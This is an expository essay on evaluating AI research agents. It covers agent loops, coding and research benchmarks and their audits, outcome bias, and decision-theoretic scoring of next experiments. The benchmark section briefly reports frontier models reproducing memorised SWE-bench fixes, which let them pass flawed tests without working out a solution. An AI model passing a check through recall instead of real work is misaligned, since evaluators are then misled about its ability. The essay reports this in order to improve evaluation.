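# Evaluating autonomous research agents when no single next experiment is correct

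## Background: how a research agent works and what a benchmark needs

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them, reads the results and decides what to do next, with little or no human help. Today's research agents are built on large language models, and many work on machine learning itself, where an experiment is a program and its result is a number in a log file. Evaluators can check much of this work by seeing whether the code runs and whether the final model scores well. The agent's choice of next experiment is harder to grade, because at most points in a project several choices are defensible and nobody has a list of the right ones.

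Machines that choose their own experiments are older than language models. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) trace them to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genomics, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, and to automated machine learning, in which an algorithm searches a space of settings that people have fixed in advance. Both had checks built into their design, as the Robot Scientist programme logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form, and automated machine learning had an objective that a computer could score. Language-model agents can do far more kinds of tasks, but mostly without such checks. Ding and colleagues call a system an autonomous research agent if the system, rather than a person, selects the next action in at least one stage of research.

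### The loop

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes each step of the cycle for an agent that had to improve the design of an image-recognition network. The agent begins each experiment by reading its own research log. It proposes a hypothesis that changes a single variable, writes down the motivation, edits the code and checks that the change fits the compute budget. It then enters the plan in the log, submits one job to a shared computing cluster and stops. When the job leaves the queue, the agent resumes. It reads the main metric from the training log, records the result with a short interpretation and compares it with the best design so far. If the result is better, the agent keeps the change as part of the new baseline; otherwise, it undoes the change.

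Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's preference for small, safe changes to the keep-if-better rule, because an agent that may build only on improvements will head for the nearest local optimum. They observed one run of one agent and did not test this in a controlled experiment. The software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act is called its scaffold, or harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A preference for small, safe changes may therefore come from either. To find out which, an evaluator needs the trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed and did in one run.

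Other agents use different loops. In autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent changes some training code, trains briefly and keeps the change only if the metric improves. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built a similar loop for robot navigation and found that it drifted towards refining whatever already scored best. They argue that running experiments is easier than deciding what to run next or which directions to abandon, and that the metric cannot settle those decisions. Their new system makes the agent fill in a card before each training run with its prediction and the result that would refute it, and nobody can alter those entries after the run. The card also helps evaluators, because it records what the agent expected before the result was known. The agent in *Atlas* (2026) receives a research goal and a time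 budget and works unattended through repeated cycles of exploring, diverging, analysing, experimenting and reflecting.

Safdar and Saadeldin let their agent work for about ten weeks, during which it submitted around 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Half of the substantive runs finished within about two and a half hours, and the longest took six days. Formal evaluations are shorter. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, stops an agent after 40 hours of computing on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) allowed six days and $3,000 of model use, with further credit for GPUs. Some loops also have a minimum running time. The instructions in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) require the agent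 to begin another round until its experiments have run for a set total time, and they forbid waiting or pointless repetition to fill the time.

These durations make statistical analysis difficult. Ten weeks of work gave Safdar and Saadeldin roughly a hundred hypotheses to study, all from a single trajectory in which each choice depended on earlier ones. Repeating the project ten times to average out luck would take about 24,000 GPU-hours.

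### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A task is often a folder of files. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces 82 tasks of the sort a research intern might get, and each folder holds the instructions, a settings file, a description of the computer environment, a reference solution and a test script. Agents also need a set budget of time, computing or money, because an agent with ten times the budget can try ten times as many things, and its score then partly reflects the size of its budget.

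To score an agent, a benchmark needs an answer key, which lists the responses it treats as correct, or some other rule if there is no key. Benchmarks use tests where tests can determine the result. Wang and colleagues base their headline score on whether the agent completed the task. They give no partial credit for intermediate steps, since an incomplete test script might mark a valid step as wrong. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the headline score doesn't show whether any single decision was right.

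When work has no single right answer that a test can check, graders use a rubric, which is a list of criteria marked separately. The grader can be a person or a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Anthropic's guide describes model judges as flexible and easy to scale but inconsistent from one run to the next, and advises developers to calibrate them against human graders. It also says that, for a good task, two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. Even excellent experts will often reach different verdicts on a next-step decision, the choice of which experiment or action to take given everything known at that point.

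Finally, there must be reason to believe that a benchmark's score reflects the ability it claims to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn want to measure research taste, which they define as skill in picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. An agent could do badly on a research task because it writes poor code, so the model under test describes experiments in words and a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code for them. Differences in coding skill should then have little effect on the score. However, the benchmark gives the agent its problem, so it does not measure skill in picking one.

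Counting a system's accepted papers gives little evidence of how reliably it does good research, even though each acceptance is real. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a developer can submit many machine-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

### A training run fails

Suppose a team is training a language model, and the loss, the measure of error that training should reduce, jumps and stays high. From what the team knows, any of three changes could be the cause. A new source of text entered the training data shortly before the jump. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights, is higher than in the team's previous run. The code that splits the model across GPUs is new. Each possible cause needs a different test, and the team can run only one test at a time.

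| Explanation | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training data | Restart from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and skip the batches just before the jump | 1 hour |
| Learning rate too high | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, lower the rate and train past the point of failure | 8 hours |
| Bug in the splitting code | Train a small model twice, with the splitting and without it | 24 hours |

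One researcher would test the data, because the test takes only an hour. A colleague has seen two earlier runs fail the same way when the learning rate was too high, and thinks the data test isn't worth even an hour. Jumps sometimes vanish after a restart for no clear reason, so a good result would not prove that the data were to blame. A third researcher considers a bug in the code the least likely of the three causes but would still test for it first. If there is a bug, everything the team has trained with that code is suspect, including the small experiments that led to the current design, and every further day on the big run may be wasted.

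They have the same evidence in front of them. What differs is how likely they think each explanation is, how far they would trust each test and how much they fear each kind of mistake, and none of them has blundered. All three tests belong to the acceptable set: the next steps that a competent researcher could defend on the evidence available at the time. The set has limits. Changing the data, the learning rate and the code together and restarting from the beginning would throw away weeks of training, and even if it worked the team would not know why. (Whether probabilities and costs can rank the three tests is a question for decision theory.)

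Real training runs often produce choices like this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, records a loss that jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of the largest model's first training phase. The team's standard response was to restart from the latest checkpoint, which repeats at most 250 steps. The loss jumped again at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point but meant repeating some 3,500 steps, or about 120 billion tokens (word fragments) of training. The problem then reappeared later in the run, which restarted more than forty times from a single checkpoint before a deeper rollback fixed it. The first restart from a recent checkpoint is easy to defend because it repeats so little training. The fortieth is harder to defend, although the team had chosen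 to let its automatic monitor keep restarting so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention. The set of acceptable choices shrinks as evidence comes in, so an evaluator has to know at which point in the run to define it.

The imaginary team at least has an obvious failure to investigate. In *Numbat*, Tran and Dang (2026) rebuilt a machine-learning system from scratch, checked it against an established one, and found that a defective training run seldom fails outright. It usually produces a slightly worse model without an obvious sign of error. An agent may therefore have to notice a problem before it can choose a test.

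### Reasonable, lucky and well executed

Three questions about a decision are easily confused: whether it was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, whether it turned out well, and whether whoever made it carried it out correctly.

Any combination of answers is possible. If the cause was the bug, the researcher who tested the data made a reasonable choice that did not find the cause. Someone who changed everything at once and saw the loss come down made a bad choice and got lucky. Poor execution can also make a good choice look bad. Suppose the team decides to test the data, but an error in its code skips the wrong batches. The loss jumps again, so the team wrongly rules out bad data and spends the next two days testing other explanations. An evaluator who sees only those two days will mark down the team's choice instead of its execution.

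Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* has a real example of each problem. It describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a small open model, on 384 GPUs. Within hours of launch, the training speed collapsed. The full run differed from the trial runs in the size of the dataset, the number of training steps and possibly the state of the hardware. The engineers suspected hardware first, because neither of the other changes should have slowed training down. They found and fixed a storage bottleneck, but sharp drops continued. Still suspecting hardware, they repeated the run on single machines and saw the same drops on every one, which ruled hardware out. Hardware had been a good guess, but the cause was the number of steps, because the data-loading code built an index that grew with it.

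The execution problem was worse. Before the main run, the engineers compared optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. Two promising ones kept diverging on a larger model, so the engineers chose a conventional one instead. They later found that their code gave the same random seed to every GPU that held a part of the model, and they had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens. Hugging Face says this bug may also have caused the divergence but hasn't confirmed it, so a comparison that was worth running may have given the wrong result.

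Psychologists call judging a decision by its result, instead of by what the decision-maker knew, outcome bias. They have also found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) applies both ideas to AI agents, which increasingly write lessons from past runs into a memory and read them before the next run. Its experiment holds the quality of a past decision fixed, assigns the outcome by chance, and tests whether the lesson the agent writes changes which tool it picks next time. Outcome bias could therefore affect both the agent being tested and the person grading it.

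The difficulty for evaluators is that outcomes are the easiest evidence to collect. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that evaluators often have no practical way to list the right choices, and that if they score outcomes instead, they are measuring something other than the quality of the decision. The second claim is slightly too strong, because luck evens out over enough independent decisions, and a researcher whose experiments keep succeeding is probably choosing them well. But this takes many decisions, and long research runs contain few, each dependent on the one before.

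### Why it matters who chooses well

Kirgis and colleagues note that many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that AI agents will take over AI research. How fast progress could then be depends partly on how well agents choose experiments, because computing power is limited and better choices get more out of each GPU-hour. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimates of research taste and its rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that their trend continues and that their eight tasks resemble work at the leading laboratories. Even so, such a large shift from one input is a good reason to examine how that input was measured.

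How much a laboratory can delegate to an agent also depends on which kind of mistake the agent makes. Safdar and Saadeldin left every tactical decision to their agent and stepped in only to change the brief, give it more tools or repair a fault. Tests and code review will catch much of the damage from bad code, but an agent that codes well and chooses experiments badly will pass those checks and spend six days of computing on an experiment no one needed. A researcher therefore has to approve each of that agent's expensive runs before it starts.

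## Why software-engineering benchmarks do not transfer to research

Programming, like research, has no single right answer, and two engineers seldom fix a bug with the same code. Evaluators can still grade coding agents automatically. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known method, which relies on several features of bug fixing that research mostly lacks.

### How SWE-bench marks a bug fix

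Each of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench is based on a code change that a programmer had already made to resolve a GitHub issue, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing.

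The agent gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, on average 438,000 lines of code. It doesn't see the tests or the human fix. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The agent has to find the responsible code and submit a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The evaluator applies the patch and runs tests that failed on the old code, which should pass once the bug is gone. It also runs tests that passed on the old code, which should still pass, to check that the patch has broken nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

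The programmer who fixed the Django bug changed the symbol that marks the end of the text in a search pattern. An agent could instead add a line of code that rejects line breaks. Both fixes would pass a test that checks that Django rejects a username containing a line break, because the test depends only on what the code does. The result would also be the same however many wrong files the agent tried first. The tests in effect define a set of acceptable fixes without listing them, and an evaluator of research decisions would like to define acceptable decisions in the same way.

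### Four assumptions and a failed training run

Software-engineering benchmarks work because someone has specified the goal before the agent starts, checking an answer takes little time or effort, only the final state of the code matters, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. All four conditions are in doubt when an agent investigates why a training run's loss jumped and the cause could be bad data, a high learning rate or a bug in the splitting code.

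A research goal can be hard to turn into a test. Suppose a team mainly wants to know why the loss rose during a training run. An evaluator could require the loss to come back down and stay down for 5,000 steps, but an agent that changed everything at once might pass that test without finding the cause. Unless the evaluator planted the fault, nobody can write a test for finding the cause until somebody knows what it is. The goal can also change during the investigation. If the data-splitting code is to blame, rechecking earlier experiments may become more urgent than saving this run.

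Research decisions are also harder to check than code patches. Unit tests usually finish in minutes, so an evaluator can run them on thousands of patches. To learn which of the three diagnostic tests would have helped the team most, an evaluator would have to run all three from the same starting point. This would take 33 hours of computing for a single decision, and more if the evaluator repeated each test because jumps in the loss sometimes vanish by chance. A quick check can also mislead. In the K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped again long after the engineers had got past the original trouble spot.

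The end state alone omits most of the information needed to evaluate a researcher's decisions. One researcher might test the data, then the learning rate, then the code, and find the bug after 33 hours, while another starts with the code and finds it after 24. Both hand over the same corrected file, so a test of the file gives the same result for each. This is mostly a strength in a coding benchmark, because a wrong guess usually wastes little time or compute and leaves no trace in the patch. In research, a wrong guess can use up a day of GPU time. The record of what the team tried is also part of the product, because the team will use it to decide what to run next.

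The rule that failure earns nothing does the most damage. Suppose the team spends its 24 hours training a small model with the splitting code and again without it, and the two versions behave identically. The big run is as broken as before. Under SWE-bench's rule, whoever chose that experiment gets zero, the same as someone who did nothing all day. Yet the team now has good reason to trust its earlier experiments and can concentrate on the data and the learning rate. (It isn't proof, as some bugs appear only in large models.)

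Giving credit for every negative result would not solve this. If a mistake in the settings had left the splitting switched off both times, the two models would also have behaved identically, and the team would have learned nothing. To tell the useful negative result from the useless one, a grader has to examine how the team ran the experiment.

### The same assumptions weaken in software

Even for code, writing tests that accept every correct answer has proved hard. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it that February.

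The company had at least six engineers audit each of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. These were hard cases, so the share for the whole benchmark is lower. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had once estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

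Most of the faulty tests were too narrow and checked how the agent solved the problem as well as whether it did. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too broad. One pull request had fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one, so the goal was not fully specified in advance.

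The models had also seen some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix for the Django username task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI found similar recall in every frontier model it tested. This makes the faulty tests worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply an arbitrary name that it could not have worked out. OpenAI recommended that developers move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

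Tests can also pass work that the project would not accept. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for their own projects, without telling them who or what wrote them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, some for poor style and others because they did not properly fix the bug or broke other code. METR doesn't treat this as a limit on the agents' abilities, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

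METR's control group may matter more for research evaluation. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The review conditions were somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and there were no automatic checks. Still, if experts reject about a third of the work their own projects had merged, an evaluator should expect at least as much disagreement about which experiment to run next.

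*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that judges patches by whether a maintainer would merge them. Open-source maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, and the remaining criteria are weighted. If an agent has picked different function names, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which deals with the `get_annotation` problem. Before a task goes into use, its author checks that the grading rejects a deliberately bad solution and accepts a valid one that differs from the reference.

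Tests of behaviour can miss flaws in how code is designed. In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the code. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user sees exactly the right text, but the patch fails a blocker because, if someone later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place.

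Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has more criteria of this kind. Many concern things the agent should infer without being told, such as that a bug in one part of the code also exists in a neighbouring part. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. When Cognition introduced the series, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, so that models could not learn the answers. Outsiders therefore cannot audit the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, and the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* results is labelled "Not enough info".

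### ARE-bench: taking over an unfinished project

A half-finished research project also has conventions that nobody restates with each request. In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respect them. They recruited researchers who were using AI agents in their own projects, collected the session records and cut each one at a single request, such as repairing a training script or restructuring a paper. A new agent then takes over, given the request, a summary of the earlier requests still in force (about ten on average) and the workspace as it stood. The average workspace holds 41 files, which can include outdated drafts and the remains of failed attempts.

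The 75 tasks come with 1,173 yes-or-no checklist items, which the agent never sees. The items check only what the agent delivers, so it can use any method. Researchers' later complaints often revealed unstated requirements. Lin and colleagues wrote items from these complaints only when a competent researcher could have inferred the requirement at the time of the request. This is a sensible guard against hindsight, although someone still has to judge what was inferable. The benchmark does not use the original agent's output as the answer key, because the rest of the session often showed that it had fallen short.

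Seven models attempted every task three times, and a model judge graded the results. A run counted as a success only if it passed every item. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 66.2% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five each succeeded in less than 40%. With partial credit, all seven scored between 80% and 93%. Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items.

To find out which requirements caused the failures, Lin and colleagues kept the work and verdicts the same and changed only which items counted. They compared three models that looked equally good on a narrow check of the stated deliverables and general professional norms.

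| Model | Deliverables and general norms | With project history and workspace requirements added | Full checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

Part of the fall is arithmetic, since adding items to an all-or-nothing checklist can lower the pass rate but not raise it. The widening gap between the models is better evidence. DeepSeek and Kimi were less than half a point apart on the narrow check and more than 11 points apart once both faced the same additional items, so an evaluator who used only the narrow check would have rated them as equals.

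One task resembles the imaginary team's problem. The agent had to get training working again for CylindFormer, a model that matches camera images to three-dimensional scans. Two runs both succeeded in the obvious sense: the model trained and its parameters changed. One passed all 20 items and the other 16. The weaker run had altered how the code aligned coordinates, labelled overlapping regions and calculated the loss, contrary to the paper in the workspace. A test that asked only whether training had resumed would have passed both, and the researcher would have gone on to train a different method from the one in the paper. (Lin and colleagues did not measure whether the final accuracy differed.)

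On average, the models met all the relevant items in 86% of cases for preparing data and software, 71% for code, 59% for experimental design and 57% for running experiments. Lin and colleagues suggest that installation and coding give an agent direct feedback, whereas design requires it to judge whether an experiment can answer the question.

The exact figures are uncertain. GPT-6.1-Sol ran in a different scaffold from the other models, which may account for some of its lead. When two other model judges marked a subset of the work, they agreed on 92.8% of items and ranked the models in nearly the same order. But each task has about 16 items, and changing the verdict on one can turn a success into a failure. Lin and colleagues have not yet compared the judges with independent human markers.

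ARE-bench has a larger gap as a test of how well agents choose experiments, because in every task a researcher had already decided what the agent should do next. The agent may have to design an experiment within the researcher's request, but it never has to decide whether the project needs a new experiment, a repair or a change of direction.

### What tests can still do

Much of a research agent's work is programming, which tests can evaluate well. An agent that can't produce working code can't carry out its experiments, however well it chooses them. Some research problems also have a metric to improve, and MLE-bench and RE-Bench score agents on such metrics. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on FrontierCS 2, whose creators at Berkeley delete the code for a published paper's main contribution and give an agent five hours to write something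 better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 papers. This is impressive research engineering, but the agent was working on questions that the original researchers had chosen.

Test scripts can also assess some kinds of judgement if a task presents a situation with a known right response. Some of the research-intern tasks of Wang and colleagues, for example, use scripts to check whether an agent recognises a dead end or disagrees with a bad instruction. The best combination of model and scaffold passed 68.3% of the whole task set. How far this approach extends is a matter of opinion. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) rates scripts as highly suitable for structured computation but only moderately suitable for realistic scientific workflows, which it leaves to a model judge with an expert's rubric. It does not test these ratings experimentally.

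Test results are also harder to dispute than opinions. Anyone can rerun a test in the same software environment and get the same result, and a fluent write-up does not change it. Test writers do build their own preferences into tests, as `get_annotation` shows, but OpenAI's auditors could point to the line that was wrong. METR's maintainers gave reasons for rejecting work their projects had once merged, but there is no test anyone can rerun to see who was right.

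Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, take this approach furthest. They gave seven models 36 long tasks in which an automatic verifier scores each attempt. They calculated three measures of the process from the recorded scores and errors, without using a model as a judge. "Solution framing" depends on how high an agent's best score gets and how early, "execution" on whether its changes run correctly, and "feedback control" on whether it keeps its gains and recovers from setbacks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal final scores and identical framing scores, but GPT-5.5 was better at execution and Gemini at feedback control.

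Li and colleagues could do this because every task had a fixed objective, a verifier and an expert's solution for comparison. To judge whether the agents' solutions were new, they had to use model judges, which found only three novel approaches among 252. The framing measure also rewards only early gains. An agent that spent its first two hours ruling out a serious bug would score lower than one that went straight for a quick improvement, even if any competent researcher would have checked for the bug first.

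## Can theory say which experiment is best?

Whether an agent wastes two hours by checking for a bug depends on how likely the bug is, what resources the check uses and what else the agent could have done with the time. Since the 1950s, statisticians have had a theory that combines these quantities to rank experiments before anyone runs them. Once someone specifies the probabilities, the resources required and the goal, the calculation usually identifies one best experiment, but reasonable researchers disagree about all of those inputs.

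### How to score an experiment in advance

In 1956, the statistician Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the information it provides, using a measure that Claude Shannon had developed for communication. The calculation starts with a probability for each possible explanation. Shannon's measure, entropy, turns those probabilities into an amount of uncertainty, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. For each result the experiment might give, Bayes' rule supplies updated probabilities, which have an entropy of their own. The expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, where likelier results count for more:

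EIG = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

A surprising result can leave a researcher less certain than before, but the average gain in certainty is never negative. It is zero only when the result is unrelated to which explanation is true.

Lindley's aim was to gain knowledge about the world, and he did not consider decisions. *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) treats the choice of experiment as a decision. The experimenter states how valuable each possible outcome would be, then picks the design with the highest expected value from a given set. Information gain is one of several measures of value, and the best design for estimating a quantity may not be the best for predicting a new one.

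Huan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, give an example with a single sensor and a substance spreading from an unknown source. The best position for finding the source is fairly near the middle of the area, but the best position for predicting the concentration at a particular place later on is quite different. Statisticians have also not agreed on how to measure the information in an experiment, as Ginebra (2007) points out in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*.

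### The failed training run in numbers

In the example of the team whose loss jumped, suppose the probability is 0.5 that bad data caused the jump, 0.3 that a high learning rate did, and 0.2 that a bug in the splitting code did. Assume also that exactly one of these is the cause, and that each test perfectly confirms or excludes its own explanation.

The team starts with 1.49 bits of uncertainty. The data test has a 50% chance of showing that the data caused the problem, which would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise, it will rule out the data and leave two explanations with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.49 bits, so the expected gain is 1.00 bit. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation. The first team's tests take 1, 8 and 24 hours. The last column is for a second team, which is considering the same three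 explanations for a much smaller model. Its last clean checkpoint is from much earlier in training, so its data test uses the most compute, at 4 GPU-hours, while the other two use 2 and 1.

| Test | Probability of that cause | Expected gain (bits) | Gain per hour, first team | Gain per GPU-hour, second team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Learning rate | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
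| Splitting code | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

Both teams have the same beliefs and would learn the same amount from each test. But to get the most information per unit of compute, the first team should test the data first, and the second should test the code first.

The choice of experiment depends on the researcher's beliefs as much as on the GPU-hours each test takes. Suppose someone on the second team has seen several runs fail because of a high learning rate, and puts the probabilities at 0.35 for the data, 0.60 for the learning rate and 0.05 for the code. The gains per GPU-hour become 0.23, 0.49 and 0.29 respectively, so the learning-rate test now ranks first.

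Doubts about a test's reliability also change its score. If a restart alone makes the jump vanish in 30% of the cases where the data did not cause it, the expected gain from the data test drops from 1.00 bit to 0.49, the lowest of the three tests. At one hour, the data test would still give the first team the highest expected gain per hour.

Even changing the assumption about when a failure becomes visible can reverse a ranking. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt advises researchers to start with the parts of a project that teach them the most per unit of time. In one of his examples, a project succeeds only if two tasks do. The easy task takes 30 minutes and works 90% of the time, and the hard one takes four hours and works 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end of a task, the easy task should come first, because stopping if it fails saves an average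 of 24 minutes of work on the hard task, while the reverse order saves 18 minutes. If a failure can appear at any minute, the hard task should come first by a small margin. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice.

### Information and what it is worth

A researcher can learn a lot from an experiment but have no use for the knowledge. The value of information is the benefit of learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts usually express it in money when attitudes to risk don't matter. It can also be expressed in GPU-hours. A team can calculate it by comparing the best choice it can make now with the best choices it could make after each result.

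Suppose the first team is deciding whether to trust the small experiments it ran with the new splitting code. Repeating them would take 100 hours. Trusting them when the code has a bug would waste 1,000 hours of later training. With a 20% chance of a bug, trusting them wastes 200 hours on average, so a team that can't test the code should repeat them. If the team tests the code first, it repeats the experiments only when it finds a bug, which takes 20 hours on average. The test therefore saves an average of 80 hours, before subtracting the time the test takes.

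The data test is worth 50 hours and the learning-rate test 30. Both help only by ruling out the code, as when the data turns out to have caused the jump. So the test with the smallest gain in bits is the most valuable for this decision. The researcher who wanted to test the code first made a similar argument.

If a bug would waste only 80 hours of later training, the team should keep its experiments even if it knows there is a bug, because repeating them would take more than 80 hours. All three tests then have no value for this decision, although their gains in bits are the same as before.

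*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) gives a rule for ordering repairs, using the example of a computer that won't print. If exactly one component is faulty, and no repair changes the cost of another, the plan with the lowest expected cost is to divide each component's probability of being faulty by its cost and check the components from the highest ratio to the lowest. For the first team, the ratios are 0.5 for the data, about 0.04 for the learning rate and 0.01 for the code. A team that only wants its run working again should therefore start with the data, though a team worried about its earlier experiments has a reason to look at the code.

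### The best single step and the best plan

So far we have considered each test on its own. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call this a myopic analysis because it assumes that only one more test will take place, even when there is time for many. The decision about the old experiments shows how much this assumption can matter. The table gives the average time each plan takes in hours, including the tests and any repeated experiments.

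| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Repeat the experiments without testing | 100 |
| Learning-rate test only | 78 |
| Data test only | 51 |
| Code test only | 44 |
| Data test, then the learning-rate test if the data are cleared | 25 |

Anyone looking only one step ahead would choose the code test. The best plan is to test the data first and never run the 24-hour code test, because once the team has cleared the data and the learning rate, a bug is the only remaining explanation. Looking one step ahead makes the data test seem worse than it is, because it means assuming that the team would have to repeat its experiments immediately after clearing the data.

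One-step planning can fail even more completely. Krause and Guestrin, in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an example that amounts to asking whether two switches are in the same position. If each is equally likely to be on or off, looking at only one gives no information about the answer, but looking at both settles it. An agent that always takes the most informative next step would have no reason to look at the first switch. Research has many such pairs, such as a measurement and its control, each of which may be worthless without the other.

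One-step planning can still be useful. Krause and Guestrin also proved that if the results are independent of one another once the true explanation is known, and all tests cost the same, repeatedly adding the most informative test yields at least 63% as much information as the best set of the same size. But this guarantee is about information, and may not hold for how much the tests improve a decision. In a longer paper, *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin explain that it may take several observations to convince someone to change course, even though none seems worth making on its own.

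Planning the entire sequence of experiments solves the problem in principle. Huan and colleagues describe the solution as a policy, a rule that picks each experiment based on what the researcher knows at that point and accounts for all the experiments still to come. The best choice then depends on how many experiments remain, so two researchers with identical beliefs may need to choose differently. An agent with six days left has time to build a measuring tool that an agent with six hours left should skip. Finding the best policy is computationally very hard, and most existing methods choose experiments one step at a time.

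### From one right answer to a measure of loss

An evaluator therefore has to specify at least the beliefs, the costs, the goal and the horizon (how much more work the plan allows for) before grading a next-step decision. A small problem like this one then has a best answer, but giving credit only for that answer would be unfair because other choices can be almost as good.

Suppose the second team's only goal is to identify the cause. If it continues sensibly after the first experiment, it needs an average of 2.6 GPU-hours when it starts with the code, 2.7 when it starts with the learning rate, and 4.5 when it starts with the data. Starting with the learning rate therefore takes six minutes longer than starting with the code, while starting with the data takes nearly two hours longer. An answer key with one correct answer would give both of these choices a zero. The gains per GPU-hour, 0.72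 for the code and 0.44 for the learning rate, also greatly exaggerate how much worse it is to start with the learning rate than with the code.

A better score is the loss relative to the best option, which decision theorists call regret:

loss(choice) = value of the best option − value of the choice

The evaluator calculates both values from what was known at the time, so a lucky result earns no extra credit. The evaluator can add up these losses over a long run and use them to distinguish small errors from large ones. Some benchmarks with simulated worlds allow this calculation because their designers wrote the worlds.

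The evaluator can define the acceptable set similarly, by listing the beliefs, costs, goals and horizons that a competent researcher might have and choosing a tolerance. An experiment belongs to the set if its loss is within the tolerance for at least one combination of these. This allows for honest disagreement, but the evaluator has to keep the list short, because almost any experiment would pass if the list included enough strange beliefs.

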